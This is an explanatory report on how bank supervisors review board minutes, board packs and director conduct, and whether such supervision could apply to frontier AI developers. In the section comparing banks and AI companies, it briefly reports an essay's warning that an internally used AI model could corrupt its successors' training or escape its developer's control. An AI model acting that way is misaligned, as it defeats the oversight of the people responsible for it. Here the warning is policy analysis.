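# Supervisory review of board minutes and director meetings at AI companies

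## Why would a public official want to read a company's board minutes?

Bank supervisors, the public officials who oversee banks, read the papers that go to a bank's board of directors and the minutes of its meetings. They also interview directors and sometimes sit in on a meeting. They do this to find out whether the directors question the bank's executives. A few writers on AI policy now want officials to have similar access to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's board has drawn the most attention of any AI company's. It fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was reinstated after what Gadinis (2026) describes as a revolt of more than 700 employees.

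### What a board does and what it has to go on

A board of directors oversees a company's managers, who make the daily decisions. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the strategy, and monitors the company's risks. A bank's board also sets a *risk appetite*, a written limit, decided in advance, on the amount and kinds of risk the bank may take. It might, for instance, cap lending on office buildings at a fixed share of the bank's capital. The Basel Committee, an international committee in which bank supervisors agree common standards, sets out this duty in its guidelines, *Corporate governance* (2026). Under the guidelines, managers who ignore the limit should face consequences, which can include dismissal.

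An independent director has no executive job in the company and no significant financial tie to it. (British and European documents usually speak of non-executive directors.) Independent directors are there to provide *challenge*, which means questioning management, demanding evidence, or changing, delaying or refusing a proposal. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2018), which supervises Britain's banks and insurers, expects to see evidence of challenge, especially on key strategic decisions. It also wants board meetings to be open discussions rather than stage-managed ones.

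Directors do a demanding job part-time. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that independent directors in the United States now spend a little over 300 hours a year on the role, or about six hours a week, up from under 250 hours a year a decade earlier. The average board of a listed American company has ten members, and its main committees have about four each. Directors learn almost everything they know about the company from the managers whose work they have to judge. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* treats this dependence as a structural weakness of corporate governance, and Tsang's *The Board Monitoring Function* also lists limited time and unequal access to information among the things that undermine boards as monitors. For example, a chief executive who wants approval for a new product usually controls the paper that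 makes the case for it, including the list of risks.

The *board pack* is the agenda, reports and proposals that directors receive before a meeting. Gearing-Bell's *Board reporting* puts the average pack at 220 pages in 2025, up 27 per cent since 2019, based on research covering 1,676 organisations. At two minutes a page, that takes more than seven hours to read. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) covers a survey in which half of the organisations had heard from their directors that the papers were too long. Managers can therefore keep a board uninformed by sending it too much as well as too little, and the Prudential Regulation Authority tells chairs and non-executives to guard against unworkable volumes of data.

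The US Federal Reserve's 2021 *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, for bank holding companies with assets of $100 billion or more, describes effective directors as telling managers what information they need and asking for more when the papers fall short. These directors also help set the agenda and talk to staff more junior than the chief executive's direct reports.

*Minutes* are the approved written record of a meeting, not a transcript, and can reduce an hour of argument to a single line. The Basel Committee wants a bank's records to cover the matters the board reviewed, the recommendations it made, the decisions it took and any dissenting opinions, and it wants supervisors to have them on request. It wants the same for board committees, the smaller groups that deal with subjects such as audit, risk or pay before the full board does, except that its list for them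 leaves out dissent. Directors can also meet without managers, in what is called an *executive session*. They can speak more freely there about the chief executive, so a supervisor has particular reason to care what, if anything, is recorded.

### What supervision adds to rules and audits

Officials in many fields can obtain a company's internal papers once they suspect it of breaking the law, but a supervisor can read them without that suspicion. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision by two elements. The first is the power to gather information outside any formal investigation, by reading internal documents, interviewing staff at every level and observing meetings. The second is discretion over how to respond, which can mean giving informal advice, demanding changes, delaying a product or imposing a formal penalty. Either element would be much weaker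 alone, because the official would lack either the power to act on the information or the information needed to decide how to act.

A financial audit has a narrower purpose. Outside accountants, whom the company hires and pays, check whether its accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The accounts can be accurate even if the managers are pursuing a reckless plan. An auditor can decline to approve the accounts but cannot order the managers to drop the plan.

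Supervision differs most clearly from ordinary rule enforcement when nobody breaks a rule. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives an example in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Each kind of asset has a risk weight, and the bank needs more capital for assets with higher weights. The first international rules gave a weight of zero to promises to lend that lasted up to one year, and 50 per cent to longer ones. Banks then began to write many promises lasting just under a year. Every one complied with the rule, but together they carried more risk than the rule-makers had assumed. The public could not see the shift, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could, and they wrote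 about it.

Safety inspectors also enter factories, but mostly to check whether the owner complies with the regulations. According to Tarullo, the distinctive work of a bank supervisor is to deal with lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules.

Bank supervisors can inspect loan files directly, but they also read the board's papers, partly because they have far too few people to check every loan. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the Federal Reserve's teams at 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. So supervisors look first at whether the bank has sound controls for catching its own mistakes, and examine the raw data when something looks wrong. The board oversees those controls. If the papers sent to directors show a growing risk and the minutes show that directors asked about it and got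 an answer, the supervisor has some reason to rely on the bank's controls. If the risk never reached those papers, the trouble lies with the managers or with what the board asks them for.

Supervisors also tend to see poor governance behind bank failures. A senior regulator quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Clarifying supervisory expectations for non-executive directors and boards* (2016) said they had never seen a failure without "a governance and management problem at its root". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who look back at a collapse will nearly always find a board that should have asked more questions, and the remark doesn't show how many healthy banks had equally passive boards.

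American policy has recently moved the other way. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) tell Federal Reserve staff to put a bank's material financial risks first and avoid giving excessive attention to processes, procedures and documentation that pose no material risk. An examiner could still object to thin minutes, but would need to connect them to a possible loss for the bank.

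### Why a bank's board is public business

In most companies, a bad board is mainly the shareholders' problem, because they elect the directors and lose their money if the company fails. The Basel Committee ranks bank shareholders' interests below those of depositors, at least where the bank serves the general public.

Deposit insurance is one reason for the difference. Since the 1930s the US government has insured bank deposits up to a limit, so most customers have little reason to worry about what their bank does with the money. They keep depositing money in a bank that takes excessive risks, and the insurance fund covers their insured losses if it fails. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The problem is worse at very large banks when investors expect the government to rescue them.

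Bank failures also spread. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Its collapse put pressure on other banks that shared some of its features, such as a high proportion of uninsured deposits, and two of them, Signature and First Republic, also failed. A bank's shareholders do not pay for this damage, so the bank has no reason to count it when weighing risk against profit. If enough banks weaken at once, even creditworthy households and businesses cannot borrow, and a recession deepens.

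Outsiders can't easily watch for all this themselves, because a bank's balance sheet reveals very little. An investor can see what share of the bank's assets is commercial property loans but not how carefully the bank checked the borrowers, and a bad loan may perform well until the economy weakens. A bank can also change its business faster than a manufacturer can, by putting large sums into a new line of lending within months. Tarullo's argument for an official with inside access starts from these two features of banks.

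### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The argument for supervising frontier developers rests on two parts of this case, harm to outsiders and facts that only the firm knows. If someone uses a model to help build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the company that trained the model. Wills points out that a developer may know about a jump in capability well before the public does, and that supervisors could also see how a company uses its own AI tools internally. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* goes further and argues that the gravest future risks will arise before release, when a company uses its most advanced models for its own research. It warns that such a model could corrupt the training of its successors, escape the company's control, or be stolen. Safety checks concentrated around product launches would come too late for any of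 these.

The parallel with bank supervision is looser than its advocates sometimes suggest. No government insures an AI company's customers, so the moral hazard argument does not carry over in its usual form. Outsiders can test a released model in a way that they cannot test a bank's loan book, so only unreleased models and internal decisions are truly hidden. The LessWrong essay also assumes that the stakes in AI are at least comparable to those in finance and nuclear power, and the comparison will do little to persuade readers who doubt this.

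Even for someone who accepts the premise, two differences between banking and AI matter in practice. The first is that banking has agreed measures of risk. Nobody can observe a bank's probability of failure directly, so regulators use measurable substitutes, such as the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets or the stock of cash and easily sold securities. These are imperfect, as the one-year lending promises showed, but they give supervisors and directors common figures to argue about. Developers and officials do not yet agree on how to measure whether an AI model is safe.

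The LessWrong essay treats this as a reason for flexible supervision instead of fixed rules, and some history supports it. American agencies had supervised banks for more than a century by 1985, and until that year they treated minimum capital ratios as mere guidelines. But Tarullo observes that supervisors in those years in effect decided how much risk society should accept in exchange for more lending. An AI supervisor without an agreed standard would hold the same kind of power, and would have little to compare a board's decision with except the limits and reasons the board itself had recorded. Good minutes would therefore be more valuable, but there would also be a greater danger of mistaking careful paperwork for careful judgement.

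The other difference is legal. Under the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), only licensed and supervised firms may take deposits from the public. Licensed banks must give the supervisor full access to their board, management, staff and records, and the supervisor can revoke their licence. Wills acknowledges that a legislature would first have to create something similar for frontier developers, by barring any company that refuses supervision from an activity such as training very large models.

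Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, so in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* Wills argues that governments should use it only where no other kind of regulation would do, where the goal matters more than the risks of that discretion, and where supervision could achieve the goal. Board papers can help test the last condition. How much they help depends on what an official with a bank supervisor's access would have found by reading an AI company's papers as events unfolded, and on what directors have to write down for the papers to be useful.

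## What do bank supervisors read, watch and ask?

The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* is the fullest public account of how officials examine a large bank. The Fed wrote it for its own examiners and published it, with some passages removed, in December 2025. LISCC stands for the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, a group of senior officials who advise on the supervision of the largest and most complex US banks. The manual covers many kinds of examination, from cash reserves to money laundering controls, and requires a review of the board's effectiveness every year. European supervisors also vet individual directors and sometimes watch a board at work.

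### One year at a very large American bank

A team of examiners stays with each of these banks all year, and a separate group of governance specialists works across all of them. Their superiors agree on a plan of examinations each year. Some subjects are optional, and examiners may pick one because something went wrong at a similar bank or because nobody has looked at it lately.

Between examinations, the team meets managers and reads the reports managers write for their own use, including internal audit findings and any cases where the bank exceeded its risk appetite. The Federal Reserve calls this *monitoring*. In its *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, formal findings and ratings generally come from examinations, not monitoring. If the chair of a risk committee mentions in a routine conversation that reports reach the committee late, the team would not normally issue a finding based on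 that remark, but it could decide to examine the bank's risk reporting.

The lead examiner begins an examination by drafting a plan that lists the questions the team wants to answer and assigns an examiner to each. Once colleagues have reviewed the plan, the team sends the bank an *entry letter* asking for documents and meetings. The manual sets deadlines for most of the later steps. The table shows these deadlines for an imaginary review that begins on 1 September and includes two weeks of work at the bank.

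| Latest date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 13 July | Senior colleagues review the plan |
| 26 July | The team sends the entry letter |
| 25 August | The team confirms that the bank's documents have arrived |
| 1 September | Opening meeting with the bank |
| 14 September | Work at the bank ends, and the team goes over the facts with managers |
| 5 October | The lead examiner drafts a memo of conclusions |
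| 19 October | Colleagues question the conclusions |
| 13 November | The Federal Reserve sends its letter to the bank |
| 28 December | The bank replies with a plan to fix any problems |
| 27 January | The Federal Reserve responds to the plan |

The sequence takes more than six months, and a bank's condition can change a good deal in that time. When something worries examiners, they can run an expedited examination, which needs only three to five people, a narrower plan and an emailed request for documents.

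The obvious documents to request for a board review are the year's board packs and minutes, the risk and audit committees' papers, and the policies the directors approved. The Federal Reserve also has its staff use public information and other regulators' examinations when they assess a board.

Examiners must write a note of every meeting with the bank, recording its purpose, who attended, what they discussed and what should follow. The chair and the committee chairs are especially useful to talk to, because they shape the agenda and deal directly with the bank's risk and audit staff. Other independent directors can say whether their views are heard. Directors can also start these conversations. In its 2021 guidance, the Federal Reserve describes talking to its senior supervisors as one way effective directors learn about their bank outside regular meetings.

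The same guidance suggests many of the questions. An examiner might ask the chair of the risk committee when they last spoke to the chief risk officer without the chief executive present, or ask an independent director whether the independents could call a meeting that the chair opposed. The head of the audit committee might be asked which of the auditors' complaints had stayed unresolved longest, and why. Minutes can back up some of the answers, but examiners have to ask directors to find out whether they feel able to object.

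After the visit, each examiner writes up their own conclusions. The lead examiner combines them, and both colleagues who know the bank and colleagues who know the subject then question the result. The Federal Reserve's manual requires staff to document major disagreements and pass them up to more senior officials. The Basel Committee similarly asks bank boards to keep a record of dissent.

The final letter goes to the board and senior management. It lists each problem the bank has to fix as a *Matter Requiring Attention* or, if it is more serious, a *Matter Requiring Immediate Attention*. An examiner checks progress at least once a quarter. The bank's internal auditors usually test the fix first, and the examiners then decide whether to close the matter. How much the examiners rely on the auditors depends on whether they rate the bank's audit department as effective.

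At the end of the cycle, the Federal Reserve rates the bank, and the lead examiner presents the ratings at a meeting with the bank's board. Because the examiner is there to present the ratings, they get only a limited view of how the directors treat the bank's executives.

### What counts as an effective board

The standard for the annual review is SR 21-3, the Federal Reserve's formal name for the 2021 guidance. Its $100 billion threshold applies to American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, but the guidance leaves out the American holding companies of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve lists five attributes of an effective board:

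- **It sets a clear and consistent strategy and risk appetite.** The risk appetite must be detailed enough for the chief risk officer to turn it into limits for the whole firm. If the bank wants to enter a new line of business, the directors consider the extra risk and what new controls the bank would need.
- **It tells managers what information it needs.** Directors can also tell managers to change how they prepare the papers.
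- **It holds senior managers to account.** Directors ask whether business lines are keeping to the risk appetite, look into weaknesses that persist, and review complaints, including those from whistleblowers. They also tie executives' pay to objectives that include more than profit.
- **It supports the independence of the risk and audit departments.** The chief risk officer has unrestricted access to the risk committee. The committee also oversees the risk department's budget and staffing, so that executives can't quietly starve it.
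- **It has suitable members and a suitable structure.** The board looks for a mix of skills, hires outside advisers when it needs them, and reviews its own weaknesses.

The Federal Reserve wrote principles instead of a checklist because it judged that large banks differ too much for standard requirements. For example, a board can't pass by holding a set number of meetings. The drawback is that two examiners could read the same minutes and reach different conclusions, and a bank would have trouble proving either wrong.

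The Federal Reserve (2017) first proposed the five attributes to separate what it expects of directors from what it expects of managers. One idea from that period was for boards to assess their own performance and give the results to supervisors. The final guidance treats self-evaluation as good practice but does not call for boards to submit it. The Federal Reserve gives no reason for this in the 2021 letter. An argument against submission is that directors who expect an examiner to read their self-criticism have a strong reason to tone it down, which would make the review less useful to both the board and the supervisor.

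### The effect on a bank's rating, and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve rates large holding companies on capital, liquidity (the ability to meet payments as they fall due), and governance and controls. The governance rating partly reflects the board's effectiveness. In each area, the possible ratings are, from best to worst, "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". A company that the Federal Reserve does not consider "well managed" faces limits on new activities and acquisitions.

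Until late 2025, a bank with a single "deficient-1" rating did not count as well managed. The Federal Reserve (2025) changed the rule to allow one. Suppose a bank's capital and liquidity are sound but examiners rate its governance "deficient-1", partly because its directors approve whatever managers propose. The old rule would have restricted its acquisitions, but the new one does not. A bank still loses its well-managed status if examiners rate it "deficient-2" in any category.

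Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change by saying that ratings should reflect a bank's overall soundness rather than an isolated weakness. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed it. American Banker's *Fed mulls smaller role for governance in supervisory ratings* quotes him calling the governance rating supervisors' "primary means of evaluating the management" of large institutions. He thought that a bank with serious failings in cybersecurity or consumer protection should not be free to expand. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal Reserve rated roughly 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. Since the definition of "well managed" had changed, the rise is poor evidence that boards or managers had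 improved.

The Federal Reserve has also made it harder for examiners to issue formal findings. Under the principles Guynn and Williams set out in April 2026, an examiner who sees a threat to a bank's soundness may issue a Matter Requiring Attention only if the problem has already done significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. They say harm would clearly qualify if, for example, the bank's capital fell below the level regulators call well capitalised or the bank lost a large amount of cash in a short time. Violations of law are a separate ground for action.

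Board passivity alone will rarely meet this test. An examiner who finds that directors never questioned a risky strategy would have to estimate what their silence might cost the bank. Without that estimate, the examiner can make a *supervisory observation*, which the bank is free to ignore. Guynn and Williams also now require a senior official's approval for reviews that compare several banks on the same subject. Such reviews can show examiners how much the quality of board papers varies between banks.

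Examiners rate banks themselves, including small ones, on a separate scale called CAMELS. They score capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), then use their judgement to choose an overall score. Under the current rules they give "special consideration" to management, but in May 2026 the agencies proposed to end that. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), an account of the plan by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the management score would no longer consider how a bank responds to its auditors and supervisors, or whether it has planned for management succession. Comments were due by 17 August.

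Jonathan Gould, who heads one of the agencies as Comptroller of the Currency, wanted the proposal to go further, because examiners have tended to lower a bank's management rating for weaknesses they had already counted elsewhere. Others object that financial materiality is a lagging indicator, which appears only after things have gone wrong. This second criticism matters for board papers, because examiners read them mainly to notice trouble before it reaches the accounts. If examiners must show a likely financial loss before acting, much of what they find in the minutes will come too early for them to act on.

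The Federal Reserve also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent, according to an October 2025 report that Tarullo cites.

SR 21-3 probably remains in force despite these changes. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* (2026), which lists its key actions up to 19 May 2026, does not include a withdrawal of the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Large Banking Organization Supervision (non-LISCC)*, a web page for examiners and banks, still included the guidance in early 2026. But a weak board now has less effect on a bank's rating and is less likely to lead to a formal finding. The annual board review could also change, because the Federal Reserve is rewriting its examiners' manuals to match the new principles.

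### Observers and suitability checks in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banking groups in the euro area, 114 at the latest count, and its supervisors sometimes sit in on board meetings. Koranyi (2016), in *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns*, reported that Danièle Nouy, then the ECB's top supervisor, said they might observe all or part of a meeting to see how effectively a board functions. She said they might also come to present their own conclusions, such as the results of the ECB's annual review of the bank. In the second case the directors are responding to the supervisor, so the supervisor learns less about how they treat their managers.

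SR 21-3 does not mention supervisors sitting in on meetings. It also leaves the choice of directors to the bank, whereas the ECB assesses each director's suitability. These *fit and proper* assessments cover, among other things, whether the person has enough time for the job. European law limits a director of a significant bank to one executive and two non-executive posts, or to four non-executive ones. Several posts in the same group can count as one, and posts in mainly non-commercial organisations do not count. The ECB can object even when a candidate is within the limit, and it can attach conditions to its approval. In 2018 it raised concerns about time for around one in five of the non-executive directors it assessed.

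The ECB judges these cases by comparing candidates with one another. Its *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM*, from February 2026, draws on 4,200 assessments made between early 2022 and early 2025. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the euro area's system of bank supervision.) Non-executive directors declared an average of 28 days a year for their role at the bank, up from 22 in the 2019 report. Answers ranged from 10 to 60 days. At institutions with assets above €100 billion, the average was almost 53 days. Directors held an average of four posts, including those exempt from the legal limit, and 1.3 per cent held more than 15.

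At eight hours a day, 28 days is about 224 hours, less than the 300 or so that independent directors of listed American companies report. The comparison is rough because the ECB's sample includes many subsidiaries of banking groups. The ECB also acknowledges that its figures may not reflect the time directors really spend. Banks and candidates supply them to the authority that decides whether the candidate is suitable, so they have good reason to give high estimates. Because the 2019 report showed what a typical answer was, some of the increase since then could come from candidates adjusting their answers to match.

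Still, a suitability assessment can raise the problem of an overstretched director when the director is appointed, whereas minutes only show a supervisor how a director behaved once in the post.

### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, pays closer attention to how directors behave as a group. After the 2008 financial crisis, it made behaviour and culture a separate subject of supervision and hired organisational psychologists to work alongside its financial examiners. In a typical review, the team reads documents, surveys staff or directors, interviews people individually, and watches a meeting of the board or executive team. The psychologists look at who speaks and who stays quiet, how the chair handles disagreement, and whether directors drop a question after the chief executive answers confidently. The team then discusses what it saw with the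 people it watched.

Very little of this would appear in minutes. If eight directors kept quiet because the ninth always dominated, the record might show only that the board approved the proposal unanimously. The method can therefore uncover evidence that the American review of documents can miss. But it requires specialists, and a bank will struggle to contest the findings, because a psychologist's interpretation of why directors stayed silent is much harder to refute than an estimate of losses, which the bank can answer with its own estimate. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 threshold, an American examiner who reached the same conclusion would usually have to leave it as an observation.

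### Why banks hand over the papers

Supervisors need access to do any of this. American law gives the Federal Reserve the authority to examine bank holding companies, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. Most of what supervisors tell a bank is not legally binding, as Tarullo explains, but the agencies have strong enforcement powers, and a bank that disputes a supervisor's letter knows that an order could follow. For much of their history, the agencies could do little short of closing a bank or ending its deposit insurance, which made their threats hard to carry out. In 1966 Congress let them order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it let them impose fines.

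Board papers often contain legal advice, which can make them risky to share with examiners. Communications between a client and a lawyer are *privileged*, which means that an opponent in court normally can't obtain them. A client who shows such advice to an outsider usually gives up this protection, known as *waiving* the privilege. Without an exception, a bank that gave its examiners minutes summarising its lawyers' views on a lawsuit might have to give the same pages to the people suing it. Congress added an exception to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act in 2006, so a bank that shows a privileged document to a federal banking agency during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. Banks and agencies still disagree over whether examiners can compel a bank to produce such documents, but the law removes the main reason for a willing bank to withhold them.

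Banks also need to know that what they share will stay private. American regulators treat examination reports, ratings and related correspondence as *confidential supervisory information*, and a bank may not publish its copies without permission. A bank's ordinary business records do not become secret just because an examiner has read them, so a court can still order the bank to hand over its board minutes, usually without the passages that discuss the supervisor's findings.

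Secrecy lets banks and supervisors speak frankly about a weakness that might frighten depositors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the supervisors do their job. In 2026, the American agencies received a suggestion to publish each bank's overall CAMELS score after a delay of 90 or 180 days. The public could then compare the scores with what happened next, although depositors might still run from a bank if they learned it had recently been in trouble.

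The same secrecy surrounds the ECB's visits to boardrooms. In *ECB Attendance at Bank Board Meetings*, a published exchange of letters, Kohl (2023) asked the ECB for a list of every board meeting its staff had attended since 2015, along with the related notes and correspondence. The ECB replied that its supervisors attend "just occasionally" and decide case by case. It said it kept no central register of the visits and that a search would take disproportionate resources, and it cited the professional secrecy that European law imposes on bank supervisors. Kohl offered to begin with the list alone, but the ECB never supplied it. The two sides eventually settled on a single sample case, an unnamed German bank from 2022 onwards, and the ECB closed the file. The public therefore doesn't know how many board meetings ECB supervisors have watched.

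## How can a supervisor tell whether directors challenge management?

The minutes of a bank's risk committee might read, "The committee discussed the proposal and approved it." That sentence could describe a meeting in which directors pressed the chief risk officer for an hour, or one in which they approved the proposal in two minutes without challenge. The supervisor has to judge which is more likely.

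A supervisor can compare how often a piece of evidence would turn up at a bank whose directors challenge management and at one whose directors don't. Both kinds of board approve the previous meeting's minutes, so a record of that approval doesn't help tell them apart. A passive board would seldom halve a loan that managers had proposed, so a record of that is strong evidence of challenge. When a director asks a good question, the supervisor also has to find out what happened next, because the director may have received an evasive answer and let the matter drop.

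### Signs in the packs and minutes

The table lists signs that an examiner can look for in a year's papers, and the main way in which each can mislead.

| Sign | What it can show | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes give directors' questions and the answers | Directors understood the paper, and managers could or couldn't defend it | The chair and managers can agree the questions beforehand |
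| Directors change, delay or refuse a proposal | Directors affect decisions | Managers can ask for more than they want and expect a cut |
| Directors ask for more evidence | Directors noticed a gap in the paper | The evidence may never arrive |
| Directors chase unfinished actions | Directors remember what managers promised | Managers can mark an action as closed after doing very little |
| Time spent on each item | Whether a real discussion was possible | A manager's slides may fill the whole slot |
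| Late or very long packs | Directors probably couldn't prepare | A late paper may reflect a sudden event |
| Bad news in the pack | Managers pass problems upwards | The warning may be on page 190 |
| A director votes against | At least one director will object openly | Active boards rarely split either |

Changed proposals and completed actions deserve the most weight, because in both cases managers did something they had not planned to do or might have neglected. An examiner can also check follow-up easily by picking an action from the February minutes and looking for it in the minutes of later meetings that year.

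Examiners can also check how quickly bad news reaches the board, because they read the reports that managers write for each other. If internal auditors reported a fault in March and the board pack first mentioned it in September, examiners can ask about the six-month delay without interpreting anyone's tone.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, uses several of these signs. Vision IAS's *RBI deepens scrutiny of bank board meetings and governance practices* (2025), a current-affairs digest, reports that RBI supervisors look at how much time boards spend on each agenda item and whether independent directors' remarks had any effect. They also compare audio recordings of meetings with the written minutes.

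Timing is the easiest of these to measure and probably the easiest to misread. The governance adviser Excellence Enablers asked in *Expert Expressions* whether the RBI would end up prescribing a number of minutes for each type of topic, which could leave too little time for the important ones. The RBI is also partly responsible for crowded agendas. It requires bank boards to carry out a list of reviews, and it acknowledged in its circular *Calendar of Reviews* that these take up considerable board time and may crowd out strategic matters. If an examiner finds that a board spent three minutes on each item, the regulator's own rules may be the reason.

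Norms for when directors receive board packs are a little clearer. In Bank Director's *2025 Governance Report*, a survey of American bank directors, 61 per cent received their papers more than four days before the meeting, and the typical meeting lasted four hours. A pack that arrives three days ahead is therefore unremarkable, but one that arrives the night before is unusual.

### One loan, two sets of minutes

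The following example is invented. A bank has £3 billion of capital, and its board has capped lending on office buildings at 60 per cent of that, or £1.8 billion. The bank has already lent £1.56 billion. Managers ask the board's risk committee to approve another £180 million for a developer who is building three office blocks, which would bring the total to £1.74 billion. Their paper assumes that tenants will fill 95 per cent of the space. Here is one way the committee's secretary could minute the decision:

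> The committee considered the paper on the office development loan. Following discussion, the committee approved the loan.

Here is another:

> A director asked whether the developer could pay the interest if a quarter of the space stayed empty. The head of lending said that it could not. The committee asked for repayment figures on that basis and deferred its decision. At its next meeting, the committee reviewed the figures and approved a loan of £120 million, on condition that tenants sign leases for half the space before the bank pays out any money. The head of lending will report on the leases in June.

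The short version of the minutes shows that the committee saw the paper and approved the loan, but it isn't evidence that the directors were passive. The supervisor would next check how the secretary wrote up the rest of the meeting. If every item ends with "following discussion", the wording is just house style. If the debate on executives' bonuses runs to a page, the single line on the loan looks worse. The supervisor would also check whether the pack included repayment figures for a half-empty building. If it didn't, either nobody wanted them or somebody asked for them outside the meeting.

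Interviews can help to settle which. The supervisor would see the directors one at a time and put some open questions before showing anyone the minutes:

- What worried you most about this loan?
- How much of the space has to be let before the developer can pay the interest?
- Whom did you talk to about it before the meeting?
- Did the proposal change between the first draft and the paper you approved?

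If a director recalls phoning the chief risk officer about the 95 per cent assumption, the supervisor can ask the officer to confirm the call and check whether there is an email about it. If a director can't remember the loan, that is also evidence about whether they challenged management.

The longer version is much better evidence because it shows that a director found the weak assumption, the managers' answer was unfavourable, and the loan shrank by a third. The supervisor would still ask the director where the question came from, and ask the head of lending how much the developer had originally wanted. If the developer only ever needed £120 million, the managers gave up nothing by cutting the loan. Finally, the supervisor would check the loan file. If the bank paid out the money in April, before any tenant had signed a lease, the committee's condition had no effect, and the directors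 should have learned this from the June report.

### What researchers found in real minutes

Supervisors keep their assessments of board minutes confidential, so the best public evidence comes from academics who have obtained minutes themselves. In *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) studied 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. They had a year of minutes from each company, dated between 2007 and 2009, covering 402 board and committee meetings and 2,459 items of business. These minutes record what each person said, so they are far more detailed than most minutes.

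Schwartz-Ziv coded every item by hand. She recorded whether the directors made a decision or only heard an update, and whether a decision matched the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all. She also noted requests for more information, split votes, and initiatives by directors, ranging from amending the details of a lease to writing a new policy. She reviewed all the coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the same minutes independently, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed.

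| What the directors did | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly | 2.5% of decisions |
| Split their votes | 3.3% of decisions |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative | 8.1% of items |
| Rejected a proposal, asked for more or took an initiative | 19.2% of items, 63% of meetings |

(The paper's abstract gives 3.3 per cent for disagreement with the chief executive, but the body of the paper gives 2.5 per cent.)

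These rates help a supervisor interpret a year in which the minutes record little or no challenge. Suppose directors reject or amend 2.5 per cent of proposals and each decision is independent. The chance that they approve 20 in a row unchanged is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent, so 20 straight approvals are almost no evidence that the board is passive. An absence of requests for information is stronger evidence. If directors request information on 8 per cent of items, the chance that 40 items pass without a request is 0.92⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent. In practice directors concentrated their requests on certain subjects, so long runs without a request are somewhat more likely than this. The rate of requests also varied widely between companies, from 1 to 21 per cent, so it may help supervisors distinguish between boards.

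The subjects directors challenge also matter. Boards rejected or amended 4.5 per cent of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1 per cent of those on business matters. One board spent parts of two meetings working out which employees should get a company car, and a supervisor who only counted interventions would have rated that board highly.

Some of the most important decisions never came to a vote. One company lost a major strategic partner, and its chief executive chose the replacement and reported this to the board as an update. The directors' only formal decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. An examiner who looked only at approvals would have missed the chief executive's choice of partner.

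Two of the boards thought their chief executive's budget was much too high. One made him produce a new budget with large cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that such interference verged on a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his original budget. Ordinary minutes of the second meeting might well have recorded a unanimous approval, although that meeting was more revealing than the first.

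The study is a limited guide to banks. The government appointed the directors and paid them at most $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not see conversations outside the boardroom, and they did not test whether companies whose directors asked more questions performed better.

Agarwal, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Board Conduct in Banks*, applied a similar method to the minutes of 29 Indian banks. They counted an item as deliberated if the directors asked for more information, discussed it at length, or rejected or changed the proposal. Only 20 per cent of items passed this test (18 per cent in a 2021 version). They found just five recorded dissents. Regulation and compliance made up 41 per cent of the items and risk only 10 per cent, so they concluded that bank boards spend too little effort on risk.

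The counts don't fully support that conclusion. A board could deal with 20 compliance items in ten minutes and then spend two hours on one large risk. The low rate of deliberation is also partly due to volume, since about 50 items came before a bank's board, compared with 8.5 at the Israeli companies. Fifty items in a four-hour meeting would get less than five minutes each. Still, the board committees that specialised in risk also had a low rate, deliberating on only 28 per cent of their items, and they met a third as often as the full boards.

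Bennett, Puri and Soto (2024), in *Inside the Boardroom*, used software to analyse 3,822 sets of minutes from 32 small American banks that failed between 2009 and 2013. The tone of the minutes turned clearly negative about three years before failure. Mentions of capital rose sharply in the last two years, and the boards talked less about lending and procedure. At the 25 banks with records of board membership, no independent director left in the earlier, normal years, but each bank lost about one on average in the last three years.

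The sample contains only banks that failed, so it can't show whether these changes are warning signs. Boards at banks that survived the same crisis may have sounded just as gloomy. The software also measured how worried directors sounded, not whether they challenged management. Directors can talk constantly about capital and still accept whatever the chief executive tells them about it.

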